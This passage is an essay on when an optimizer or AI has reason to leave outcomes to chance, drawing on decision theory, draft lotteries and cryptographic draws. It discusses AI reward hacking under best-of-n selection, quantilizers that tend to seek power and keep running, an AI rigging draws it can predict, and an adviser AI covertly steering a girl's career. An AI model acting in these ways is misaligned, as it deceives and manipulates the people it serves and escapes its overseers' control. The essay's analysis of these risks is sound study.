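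Bostrom sees little value in noninterference for its own sake. Another review titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes a footnote in which an advanced civilization arrives on Earth and decides to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendor. It insists on keeping the predators, including human psychopaths. The footnote is a joke, but it illustrates a fair concern that leaving people alone can leave them unprotected from one another.

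In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a peaceful sect whose members spend their own money on making paperclips. Others may think this a waste, but he calls a wish to stop it "meddling" because it concerns what people do in a sphere that is properly theirs. He thinks a visitor with the power to put the sect's factories to better use should mostly leave them alone. This restraint does not extend to child abuse in private, and Carlsmith admits that the boundaries between people's spheres are often hard to draw.

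Carlsmith's reason for restraint is partly distrust. In *An even deeper atheism*, another essay in the series, he observes that people live together without knowing what their neighbors would do with unlimited power, and that checks and balances exist partly so that they never have to find out. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he explained why some people are still reluctant to let go. Letting go means trusting whatever process takes over. Most random arrangements of the matter in a room would be worthless rather than good or bad, so anyone who trusts neither nature nor other agents will want to keep control. This argument against leaving things to chance in general has much less force against a draw among good options, or against rules that people have examined first.

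In *On green*, Carlsmith wonders whether a wise future might sometimes "let the rain fall", as a wizard does in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* though he could turn it away. But Carlsmith also suspects that much of the future's value lies in more radical change.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's vanishing AI is that, once gone, it could not stop a later AI from meddling. If it stayed to prevent this, it would be doing what *The Choice Transition* calls deliberate steering, which need not control everything but shapes which later forces emerge. The essay notes that such a force might keep its influence forever. A society that wants fixed rules but no ruler would therefore have to defend the rules itself.

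### One child's choice of career

Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl likes both carpentry and medicine. Left alone, she will become a carpenter. The AI that advises her family foresees this, and also foresees that she would be slightly happier as a doctor.

An AI can steer someone into medicine without giving her orders. It can find her a summer job with a kind surgeon and mention the woodworking course only after it is full. She applies to medical school, works hard and believes, correctly, that she decided to. But if she had been more stubborn, the AI would have tried harder, so she would have become a doctor either way. Carlsmith could still call her choice free. Habermas's contrast between upbringing and design counts against the AI, because she cannot argue with an influence she doesn't know about.

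Open advice has dangers too. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalized AI advisers, warns that they can turn an injustice into a challenge for the individual, and says the public should be able to contest the norms behind the advice. For example, if medical school costs more than a student's family can pay, an adviser may coach her to win a scholarship without mentioning that the fees may be unfair.

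Her parents have steered her too, and they could not have avoided it. Carlsmith points out in *On the abolition of man* that a very young child has no settled values for her parents to consult. She is only partly formed, so parents who teach her to share are already helping to decide what she will care about. By sixteen, she has enough character of her own that they can ask her what she wants.

Under a draw like Aleatoria's, she takes whatever job is on her ticket. Nobody has made her fit a plan, but her liking for wood has no effect on which job she gets. Her school could use chance more modestly by drawing lots to decide which two workplaces each pupil visits for a month. The draw would affect what she discovers, as luck does now, but she would decide what to do about it.

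Under fixed rules, entry standards are published, training in every trade is free, and everyone can retrain once later at public expense. The AI answers her questions but does not try to bring about either career. She becomes a carpenter and is slightly less happy than she might have been. The AI predicted this and did not prevent it, which is the drawback of fixed rules. That drawback would be unacceptable if wood dust were likely to kill her, so the rules should also require the AI to warn anyone about to choose a trade that would seriously endanger them. If she and another applicant are equally qualified for the last place at the carpentry school, the school should toss a coin.

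## Whether an optimizer can have a reason to leave an outcome to chance

When a carpentry school has one place left and two equally qualified applicants, an optimizer running the school could toss a coin, but it could just as well take whoever applied first. People who want to keep chance on purpose usually make the stronger claim that a draw can be better than any of the options it decides between. The standard theory of rational choice appears to rule this out.

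### Why a draw is never better than its best option

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

The philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses the example of a driver at a stop sign on an empty road. Stopping costs 1.1 units in time, fuel and worn brakes. Driving through is free unless a patrol officer is watching, which has a probability of 0.1, and then the fine costs 20. Driving through therefore has an expected cost of 2, and the driver should stop. If she tossed a coin to decide, the expected cost would be 1.55, which is still worse than stopping. For any two options A and B, and a draw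 that picks A with probability p:

value of the draw = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B) ≤ the larger of V(A) and V(B)

The expected value of a lottery is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. If two outcomes are equally good, a lottery between them is as good as either, so an optimizer may toss a coin but gains nothing by it.

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent's choices between lotteries fit this theory if and only if its preferences satisfy five axioms: transitivity, completeness, continuity, independence and reduction. The dispute about coin tosses concerns independence. If an agent finds A at least as good as B, independence requires it to find a lottery that yields A with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A. For example, a traveler who prefers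 Rome to Paris should prefer a one in ten chance of Rome to a one in ten chance of Paris if both tickets have the same consolation prize. The tickets differ only if she wins, and then she would rather be in Rome.

### Diamond's coin toss

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, applied this theory to ethics and concluded that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in a 1967 comment. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson retell his case. An impartial official has something indivisible that would benefit two people, Robbie and Bobbie, equally. The official can give it to either of them or toss a coin.

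| Option | Heads | Tails | Robbie's chance | Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie gets it | Robbie gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie gets it | Bobbie gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Bobbie gets it | Robbie gets it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total utility is the same in every case, yet many people think the official should toss the coin. This preference violates the independence axiom. Since the official does not mind whether Robbie or Bobbie gets the good, independence implies that replacing Robbie with Bobbie on tails does not change the value of the toss. But then Bobbie wins either way, so the toss must be worth the same as giving the good to Bobbie outright.

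Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted a lottery had any moral value of its own. Even if it did, he argued, the toss would be superfluous, because we can think of birth as a great lottery that has already given everyone an equal chance of being Robbie or Bobbie. This reply is weak, for the reason Saunders gave about school places. Robbie and Bobbie already exist, and Bobbie can complain that the official passed him over. Harsanyi's argument would also excuse an official who gave everything to Robbie for the rest of their lives.

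A better utilitarian reply is that a toss prevents favoritism and resentment. That explains much of the toss's appeal. But Diamond's supporters can say that a toss would be fairer even if nobody ever learned how the official had decided.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference for a coin toss by suggesting that a 50% chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. Suppose the value of a chance is its square root. Two 50% chances are then worth about 0.71 each, or 1.41 together, while giving one person a certainty and the other nothing is worth only 1. They think this attitude is rationally permissible, though not required. Oddly, an official who holds it should sometimes refuse free information. If the coin has already landed, she should avoid looking at it until she has settled who gets heads, because otherwise she would be choosing the winner.

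### Why not toss again?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, raises a puzzle about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother is now about to give Abigail the treat outright, and that she prefers a toss to that, so by her own preferences she should toss again.

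If she gave in every time, nobody would ever eat the treat, and anyone who charged her a cent per toss could take all her money. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one until she is back where she started with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence.

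The mother in Machina's example can answer that Benjamin has had his chance. If she cares how the treat was won, she has a reason to take the earlier toss into account. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's general defense of such agents, which is that the argument against them depends on the assumption that they should consider only what can still happen. This is much the same assumption they reject when they reject independence.

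Bradley and Stefánsson point out that another toss would make the children's chances unequal. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance is 3/4 (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) and Abigail's is 1/4. This shows what is wrong with Benjamin's request, but it does not rule out tossing again whoever wins, since two tosses of which only the second counts are as fair as one. The mother could use the same argument to justify a third toss, and so on. If she wants somebody to get the treat, she has to decide beforehand which toss will count and abide by it.

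Abiding by the result of a lottery can be wasteful. In another of Bradley and Stefánsson's cases, an official can give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, though the toss uses up a little of the good. She chooses the toss to spread the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, however, she could avoid the waste by giving the whole good to the first person. If she expects to change her mind like this, she has no reason to toss. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the chances she has already given the other two are a benefit, which changing her mind would destroy.

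*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent values some prospects for their own sake, her behavior over time does not prove her irrational by her own standards. Gustafsson rejects the idea that an agent can escape a money pump by sticking to a plan. They disagree about whether a chance somebody had in the past can still matter. The way people treat promises suggests that it can, since they think they should do what they promised yesterday even if something slightly better has come up today. But an optimizer that values only final outcomes would give no weight to past promises or past chances.

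### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

Broome keeps the independence axiom and describes the outcomes more fully. "Bobbie gets the good after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bobbie gets the good because the official picked him", and it is better because it involves no unfairness. The toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts, so the proof that a mixture can't be better than its best part does not apply. An optimizer that counts fairness among its goals can prefer the toss and still maximize expected utility.

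An optimizer can also weigh fairness against other things. Suppose the good is worth 10 to Robbie and 8 to Bobbie, and a fair procedure is worth f. A coin toss is worth 9 + f on average, so it is better than giving the good to Robbie if f is more than 1, half the difference between the two benefits. If one patient would gain twenty years from a kidney and another five, fairness would have to be worth more than seven and a half years of life to justify an even toss. This fits Piller's view that lotteries suit claims of nearly equal strength.

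The worry is that the same trick can make any preferences consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea seems to violate transitivity. But he could say that juice when the alternative is tea is a different outcome from juice when the alternative is coffee. If every such difference counts, no choice can violate the axioms.

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A reasonable person can care about unfair treatment, but it is hard to see why anyone should care that the rejected drink was tea. This answer works, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the axioms can't supply. So whether an optimizer has a reason to toss a coin for Robbie and Bobbie depends on what its designers told it to value,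 and they can include fairness without violating the axioms.

### When a draw leads to better results

Even an optimizer that cares only about who ends up with what can sometimes benefit from tossing a coin. The best-known reason is to be unpredictable. Icard's example is a penalty kick, a version of the game of matching pennies. The kicker scores if he and the goalkeeper go to different sides, and misses out if they go to the same side. If the goalkeeper knows that he kicks left with probability p, she will dive to the likelier side, and he will score with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A kicker who goes left 70 percent of the time then scores 30 percent of the time, while one who tosses a coin scores 50 percent of the time whatever the goalkeeper does.

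This does not contradict the proof about mixtures, which assumes that the world does not react to how the agent makes its choice. If the goalkeeper cannot predict the kick, and the kicker thinks she dives right 60 percent of the time, he should always kick left and expect to score 60 percent of the time.

Elster describes how the Naskapi of Labrador held a caribou's shoulder blade over a fire and chose which way to hunt from the cracks and spots that appeared. One conjecture is that this kept the animals from learning the hunters' habits. *The Power of Noise*, an essay in defense of randomizing, adds that engineers who design for the worst case typically end up randomizing too. They are like a kicker who assumes that the goalkeeper knows his plan.

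A draw can also remove incentives to cheat. American professional basketball once gave the team that finished last the first choice of new players, which rewarded teams for losing. According to Elster, the league later switched to a lottery among the worst teams. Random inspections work similarly. Suppose an inspector can visit only ten of a hundred firms, and each firm can save $1,000 by breaking the rules but must pay $12,000 if caught. If she publishes her list in advance, the other ninety firms can cheat safely. If she draws the ten by lot, the expected penalty for cheating is $1,200 per firm, which is more than the $1,000 saved.

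Elster also mentions a proposal to hold elections at random times. This would prevent a government from choosing a date that suits it, or from timing its economic policy to please voters just before a fixed date.

A researcher may randomize to convince other people. Icard distinguishes between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. Suppose a researcher has four patients and is certain that only one trait, which two of them share, could affect the result. To learn as much as possible, she should put one patient with the trait in each group, and drawing lots among all four might put both in the same group. But a government agency reviewing the trial does not know whether she arranged the groups honestly, so it may insist on a random draw.

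### Trying things out, and forgetting them

Programmers often add randomness so that a system will try new things. The Go program AlphaZero randomizes which moves it explores. Icard compares this to ordering in a restaurant, where a diner who always orders a dish she likes may never discover a better one.

But exploring does not require chance. Suppose her usual dish is worth 7 and an untried one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9, or 6.5 on average. If she will visit only once, she should order the usual, but if she will visit twice, she should try the new dish first and then order whichever is better, for an expected total of 14.5 instead of 14. In a passage Icard quotes, the physicist E. T. Jaynes claims more generally that for every randomized method there is a better one that does not randomize but takes more thought.

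Icard mainly argues that Jaynes overlooked memory. Suppose the driver will come to 35 stop signs and the wear on her brakes compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power of K. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but this requires her to remember what she has done. If she remembers nothing, she can always stop, at a cost of 28.1, or always drive through, at a cost of about 71. She does better by driving through each sign with a probability of 0.1, which has an expected cost of about 27.4.

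The same is true of an agent that has to learn from more data than it can store. Icard considers an agent that watches a coin and has to guess whether it lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, but can remember only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99 percent until the first tails and 90 percent from then on. After 100 tosses this rule is right 68 percent of the time, and by 500 it is hardly better than chance. An agent that randomly returns to guessing 99 percent about 3 percent of the time when it sees heads is right at least 77 percent of the time, however long it watches.

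Every real agent has limited memory, so this reason never disappears completely. But the forgetful driver randomizes only because she cannot follow a better plan, which has little to do with the goods people hope to get from the unbidden.

### The custody case

Searching for the best option can do more harm than good. Elster's example comes from an Oslo seminar on child custody, where his colleague Karl Moene suggested that a coin toss might settle parents' disputes. Courts in most Western countries are supposed to do what is best for the child, which usually means deciding which parent is fitter. Elster thinks this question usually has no definite answer, except in the few cases where neglect, abuse or a psychiatric disorder makes one parent clearly unfit. Even if it has an answer, searching for it can make the parents more hostile to each other and hurt the child.

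Suppose the child would be ten units better off with one parent, but nobody knows which. A coin toss picks the right parent half the time, so on average it is five units worse than a perfect decision. If the court case would harm the child by more than five units, the toss is better for the child. Elster leaves out the burden on the parents and the courts because he does not think it should stand in the way of the child's interests.

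Critics have called the proposal callous and an evasion of responsibility. They are right if a toss becomes a way to avoid looking for signs of abuse, but between two fit parents a long fight may be the less responsible choice. A more practical problem is that any parent who demands a toss gets an even chance of winning. A father who would be happy with weekends could threaten to demand a toss unless the mother gave up the house.

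Elster thinks people often search too long because of an "addiction to reason". He cites an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people chose between two apartments or kept looking, at the risk of losing both. They seemed to want a clear decision more than a good apartment. They were more likely to keep looking when both apartments were good but one was cheaper and the other closer to campus than when both were poor but one was better in every way.

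If a program could quickly and reliably predict which parent's home would make the child happier, most of the case for tossing a coin would disappear. Some of it might remain, because one parent may offer more affection and the other a steadier life. If a slightly larger bedroom in the steadier home would not settle the choice, the two homes are *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. If they were exactly tied, any improvement to one of them would settle it.

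Elster gives other examples, such as whether a tax lawyer or a public defender is more useful to society. Sometimes people do agree on a scale. In 1945 the United States Army surveyed soldiers and civilians about what should count, then used points to decide which soldiers could go home first. Elster thinks this worked because nearly everyone agreed that a soldier's contribution to the war mattered most. Without such agreement, he prefers lots to another arbitrary rule, such as choosing the tallest, because height may be linked to advantages people already have.

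However, expected utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options (the completeness axiom), so an optimizer that satisfies this axiom never finds two options incommensurable. Elster suspects that this kind of decision theory itself reflects a wish to have reasons for everything. Incommensurability could give an optimizer a reason to draw lots only if the optimizer left some options unranked, perhaps because it serves people who disagree about how to rank them.

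### Which reasons weaken as the optimizer learns more

| Reason for a draw | When it applies | What happens as the optimizer learns more |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the cost of a search | The best option is expensive to find | It weakens |
| Exploring | Some options are untried | It weakens, and a careful plan can replace the draw |
| Limited memory | The agent cannot store what it has seen or done | It weakens only if the agent's memory grows too |
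| Being unpredictable | An opponent can anticipate the agent | It remains unless the agent can outguess the opponent |
| Removing incentives to cheat | People can exploit a known rule | It remains unless the agent can detect the cheating |
| Convincing other people | They cannot check the agent's motives | It remains, and may grow stronger |
| Incommensurable claims | Nothing settles how to compare them | It remains |
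| Fairness | Claims are equal or nearly so | It remains |

Better information may show that two claims are less equal than they looked, so an optimizer that values fairness might hold fewer draws as it learns more. But if two patients need the same kidney equally, knowing more about them does not make it fairer to pick one without a draw.

An optimizer that knows far more than other people do is harder for them to check, so the need to convince them may grow. If an AI assigned school places by a calculation that nobody could follow, parents would have to trust its motives. A public draw would require less trust, provided parents could see that it wasn't rigged.

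### Drawing lots because the score may be wrong

An optimizer may also have the wrong measure of success. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. The paper it announced, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, appeared in 2016 and proposed a safer kind of agent called a quantilizer.

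A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be if somebody trusted were acting, such as an ordinary human trader. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative odds. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best 1 percent of what a human might do. This makes each of those actions 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the same limit applies to any cost that the agent's measure leaves out:

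expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to follow any of a million plans. The most profitable plan would also crash the market, at a cost of a million units. The human's expected cost is 1 unit. A maximizer would be certain to choose that plan, so its expected cost is a million units. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the crash and an expected cost of 100 units. A larger q would make it safer but less profitable.

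The bound covers only one decision. If the quantilizer made a thousand separate draws, the chance of at least one crash would be nearly 10 percent. The guarantee also assumes that whatever the measure leaves out can only make the outcome worse. *When to use quantilization* explains the reliance on human behavior by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not forget the mistakes she often makes herself. A base distribution in which people regularly crash markets would offer little protection.

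A quantilizer draws at random for safety, not to preserve the unbidden. If its designers trusted their measure completely, they would make q as small as possible so that it took the best action. A fertility clinic could likewise draw an embryo at random from the top tenth by predicted health, in case the predictions were wrong. But the parents would still be selecting for health, and would want to draw from a smaller group as the predictions improved. A quantilizer also wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky's wish for an AI that leaves people to steer their own lives, since it could still choose its gifts by forecasting what people would do.

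### What became of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied the idea to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. The agent explores until it has visited every state of its world, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. In a world of 1,000 states with rewards between 0 and 1, where the signal is false in ten states, an agent that went to the highest reward it saw might stay forever in a state whose true reward is 0. If at least 100 states show a reward of 0.9 or more, a random choice among them has at least a 90 percent chance of landing on one whose reward is reported correctly, so the agent's expected reward is at least 0.81.

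Language models use a related method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict what people want, picks the one it scores highest. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, so best-of-100 obeys the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when the scores are imperfect, stronger selection typically improves the answers at first and then makes them worse. It also gives a method for finding the right strength of selection, including for a softer version that picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores.

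Softer selection has had limited success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into movements, with 75 candidate actions. Across 60 cases, each repeated ten times, drawing too evenly among the actions wasted useful information in the scores, and favoring the highest-scoring actions too strongly meant relying on scores that were too optimistic. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

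*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests a remedy without randomness. It lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the scoring model is less reliable, and then picks the answer with the highest score. This supports Jaynes's view that more thought can replace a random draw. But the method requires a way to identify unusual answers, while a quantilizer can be used without identifying where its measure fails.

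Drawing at random does not make an agent harmless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-ranked outcomes, among the agents that tend to seek power when the base distribution makes all outcomes equally likely. If nine out of ten possible outcomes are open only to an agent that keeps itself running, most of the top outcomes for most goals will require it to keep running. A base distribution drawn from cautious human behavior might avoid this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from.

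*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds another agent. If it ranked designs for its successor by expected utility, a maximizer would probably rank near the top.

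## Whether a draw can be kept honest and left standing

An optimizer can have a good reason to hold a draw and still have an incentive to interfere with it. It could use methods that people used long before machines did: basing the draw on an event whose result it already knows, tampering with the device, or throwing out an unfavorable result.

### The horse that neighed first

According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), six Persian noblemen agreed to ride out to a suburb at sunrise and give the throne to the man whose horse neighed first. One of them, Darius, asked his groom to make sure he won. That night the groom tethered a mare in the suburb, led Darius's stallion past her several times and finally let him mount her. When the six men rode by the next morning, the stallion neighed. Herodotus adds that thunder and lightning followed out of a clear sky, and the other five took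 this as a sign, jumped down and bowed. Darius later put up a carved stone with an inscription, which Herodotus quotes, crediting his horse and his groom with helping him win the kingdom.

As far as Darius's five rivals knew, each man had one chance in six. Epistemic randomness of this kind can be enough for a fair draw, but only if everyone is equally ignorant. Elster uses the story to distinguish the danger that someone can influence a natural event from the danger that someone can predict it better than the others. Darius used the mare to influence the result, but a man who knew that his own horse always neighed at dawn could have proposed the same test and relied on prediction instead.

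An AI that forecasts well could rig draws based on many of the events that people have used as natural lotteries. Suppose it runs a draw that depends on whether an odd or even number of cars cross a bridge before noon. If it can predict the count for every bridge in the city, it can pick a bridge that will produce the winner it wants.

### Lots that hide a decision

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates wants the rulers of an ideal city to breed its guardians the way people breed hunting dogs. The best men should have children with the best women as often as possible, and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible. An open policy would cause quarrels, so he proposes that the rulers rig the lots at marriage festivals. A man who gets a poor match will then blame his luck instead of the rulers. Socrates defends the deception as a kind of medicine, which only experts should prescribe.

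An honest lottery spares the losers because nobody chose against them. Plato's rulers would get the same peace by rigging the draw, while still choosing the matches themselves. Only the guardians would think their matches were left to chance, and their children would be products of somebody's design, which Robert George objected to. The rulers would also believe they were lying for the good of the city. An AI that was sure it knew who would be happy together might reason the same way, so its good intentions don't guarantee an honest draw.

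In *The Lottery in Babylon*, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagines a society that can no longer check whether its lottery is honest. At first, barbers sell the tickets and the draw takes place in broad daylight. The organizers, later known as the Company, add fines and then jail terms. Eventually the people demand a secret lottery that costs nothing and enters every free man automatically, and every sixty nights a draw decides what will happen to him until the next. The Company uses spies and astrologers to find out what people hope for and fear. Its orders look like those of impostors, so when a drunkard gives an absurd command, he may be carrying out the result of a draw. Some Babylonians think the Company disappeared centuries ago, and others say it makes no difference whether it exists.

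In *Life, chance & life chances*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2008) calls this lottery chaotic but fair, because everyone has been both a proconsul and a slave. No Babylonian could know that it was fair, because a Company that read its secret files and handed out fates as it pleased could also have produced the narrator's ups and downs. Daston also observes that older cultures tended to invoke chance only to overcome it. The Hindu gods, for example, gambled but routinely cheated because the stakes were too high to leave to luck.

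Watching the results is a poor way to catch a cheat. Elster cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about dividing twenty marbles among five children at random. People thought a split of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 was less likely than one of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, but the even split is 1.25 times as likely as that particular uneven one. Since people expect random results to look uneven, an official who arranged uneven results by hand could arouse less suspicion than a working machine.

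### Capsules in a bowl

A draw can also go wrong when nobody cheats. In both world wars and again during the Vietnam War, the United States set the order of its military draft by pulling capsules from a glass bowl. In *Randomization and Social Affairs*, the statistician Stephen Fienberg (1971) describes how badly officials mixed the capsules.

The 1940 draw used 9,000 numbered capsules. Officials kept them in boxes of about a hundred, roughly in order, and emptied the boxes into the bowl. They stirred with a paddle made from a rafter of Independence Hall in Philadelphia, but witnesses said it was too small to reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. With proper mixing, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 15 × 10⁴⁰.

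The poor mixing probably did little harm, because each local draft board had shuffled its men's registration cards before numbering them. A man with number 450 was lucky, but he had been given that number by chance. The boards also posted their lists in public before the draw, so nobody could give a friend a good number afterward.

The draw on December 1, 1969 set the draft order for 1970 by birthday, which is fixed for each man. Two officials put the January capsules in a wooden box, then added February's and pushed the two groups together with a cardboard divider. They did the same with each later month, so they mixed January's capsules with others eleven times and December's only once. Before the draw, they poured the capsules into a bowl and did not stir them again. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

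Men with low numbers would be called up first. In a fair draw, the average number for each month should be close to 183.5. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, give the averages as 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, finds that 109 of the lowest 183 numbers went to birthdays in the second half of the year and 74 to birthdays in the first half. The odds against a difference this large occurring by chance are more than 2,000 to 1.

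Thirteen young men in Wisconsin challenged the 1969 draft lottery in court. The Harvard Crimson's *Judge May Call For New Lottery* reported that the judge saw a serious gap between the random selection the president had ordered and the actual result. He refused to dismiss the case, but he also refused to stop the draft while the case was pending. Another trial court held that the drawing was random in the ordinary sense of the word, because officials had followed no plan and had not chosen the defendant's number on purpose. The lottery did not give the men equal chances, which concerned the Wisconsin judge, but nobody had picked them, which was enough for the other court.

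Saunders would accept a biased coin if the person who calls it does not know which side it favors. By that standard the draw may have been fair, because the official in charge did not know which end of the box he had poured from and so could not have said whether January or December would end up on top. This defense would not cover a second draw by the same method, since anyone who had studied the first could have predicted the bias and loaded the box to suit a particular month. Saunders still prefers a fair coin, because it removes the suspicion that somebody knew which side the coin favored.

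### Why two coins are better than one

Elster suggests a safeguard similar to having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. One party names the event that will decide the matter, and the other says which result goes with which option. The event should be in the past, so that nobody can influence it.

Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, both want their grandmother's piano. Ann proposes to settle it by whether the town's first mayor was born on an odd or an even day, and Beth chooses which answer wins her the piano. Looking up the date beforehand does not help Ann, because Beth may pick the right answer.

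It does help if Ann can predict Beth. If Ann knows that Beth says "even" 70 percent of the time, she can name a mayor born on an odd day and win 70 percent of the time. An AI that knew Beth's habits might do better. Beth can protect herself by choosing her answer with a private coin toss. Her chance of winning is then exactly one half, however well Ann knows her or the mayor.

The Princeton statistician John Tukey used the same principle to repair the draft lottery. According to Johnson and colleagues, Senator Edward Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences for a better procedure, and the academy turned to Tukey, who drafted testimony with the help of five other statisticians. Tukey wrote that nobody can tell from a single result whether a process was random, so people have to understand the process itself. In his simplest example, two people each toss their own coin, and the outcome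 depends on whether the coins match. Even if one person brings a two-headed penny, the chance of a match is still one half, provided the other coin is fair.

If one coin lands heads with probability ½ + a and the other with probability ½ + b, then:

chance of a match = (½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab

Two coins that each land heads 60 percent of the time will match 52 percent of the time. Combining them this way removes most of the bias, and it would remove all of it if either coin were fair.

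For the draft, Tukey proposed pairing each date at random with a number from 501 to 866, and then pairing those numbers at random with the numbers from 1 to 366. If June 16 was paired with 864, and 864 with 137, men born on June 16 would be 137th in line. Poor mixing at one stage would do little damage if the other stage worked. The Selective Service, which ran the draft, adopted the statisticians' approach. In the next year's draw, Starr finds, 94 of the 182 lowest numbers went to the first half of the year and 88 to the second, a difference well within the range of chance.

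### Sealed numbers

Two coins protect both sides only if neither person can see the other's coin before placing their own. This is a problem online, where one person's message has to arrive first. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026) describes the usual solution, called commit-and-reveal, and proposes an improved version.

The method relies on a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint. Anyone can compute the hash of a number, but nobody can in practice work backward from the hash to a long random number, or find a different number with the same hash. Publishing a hash is therefore like handing over a sealed envelope. A simple version for three applicants, numbered 0, 1 and 2, works like this:

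1. Each applicant secretly chooses a long random number and publishes its hash.
2. Once all three hashes are public, each applicant publishes the number itself, and the others check that it fits the hash.
3. Everyone adds up the three numbers and divides by 3. The remainder is the number of the winner.

Suppose three applicants choose the short numbers 14, 7 and 23. These add up to 44, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so applicant 2 wins. If just one applicant chooses at random, all three remainders are equally likely, even if the other two conspire.

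The applicant who publishes last can bias the draw. She has already seen the other numbers, so she can work out who will win and refuse to publish if she would lose. If the group then starts again, she gets a second try, which raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 5/9 (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3).

Organizers often demand a deposit from each participant and keep it if the person fails to publish. Ferreira and colleagues note that this works only while the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating. Organizers can also add a calculation that takes longer than the time allowed for publishing, so that the last person cannot learn the result before she has to decide whether to publish.

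Their own design continues when people decline to publish, using the hash in place of each missing number. It also adds a value from a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, one block of records at a time. This value comes from a block that will not exist until publishing has closed. The last person can still choose whether to publish, but she can't tell which choice would help her.

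Ferreira and colleagues admit that whoever produces the blocks might leave out some people's numbers or try to influence the final value. Their description suggests that the person who set up the lottery could also avoid a winner they disliked by waiting too long, because that person has to trigger the final calculation within 255 blocks of the deadline.

They tested the system on 10,000 simulated lotteries with five participants each, and the wins were spread as evenly as chance would predict. This is reassuring about ordinary use. But the test included no cheats, so it is weak evidence of how the system would cope with one. The 1969 draft officials were merely careless, whereas Darius cheated on purpose.

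### Randomness that nobody could have known

Instead of supplying the randomness themselves, participants can take it from a public beacon, a service proposed by the computer scientist Michael Rabin that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. A town could publish a numbered list of applicants on Monday and announce that it will use the beacon's number at noon on Friday to choose among them. Anyone could then repeat the calculation. But the town would have to trust the beacon's operator, who might know Friday's number in advance or pick it. Adding the numbers from two beacons run by rivals would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Tukey's two coins do.

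A very capable AI might still predict the output of a beacon that depends on an ordinary physical process or a computer program. Quantum physics can rule this out with an experiment that works like a game. Two stations stand far apart. Each receives a random question, 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1 before any signal could arrive from the other. They win if their answers match, unless both questions were 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

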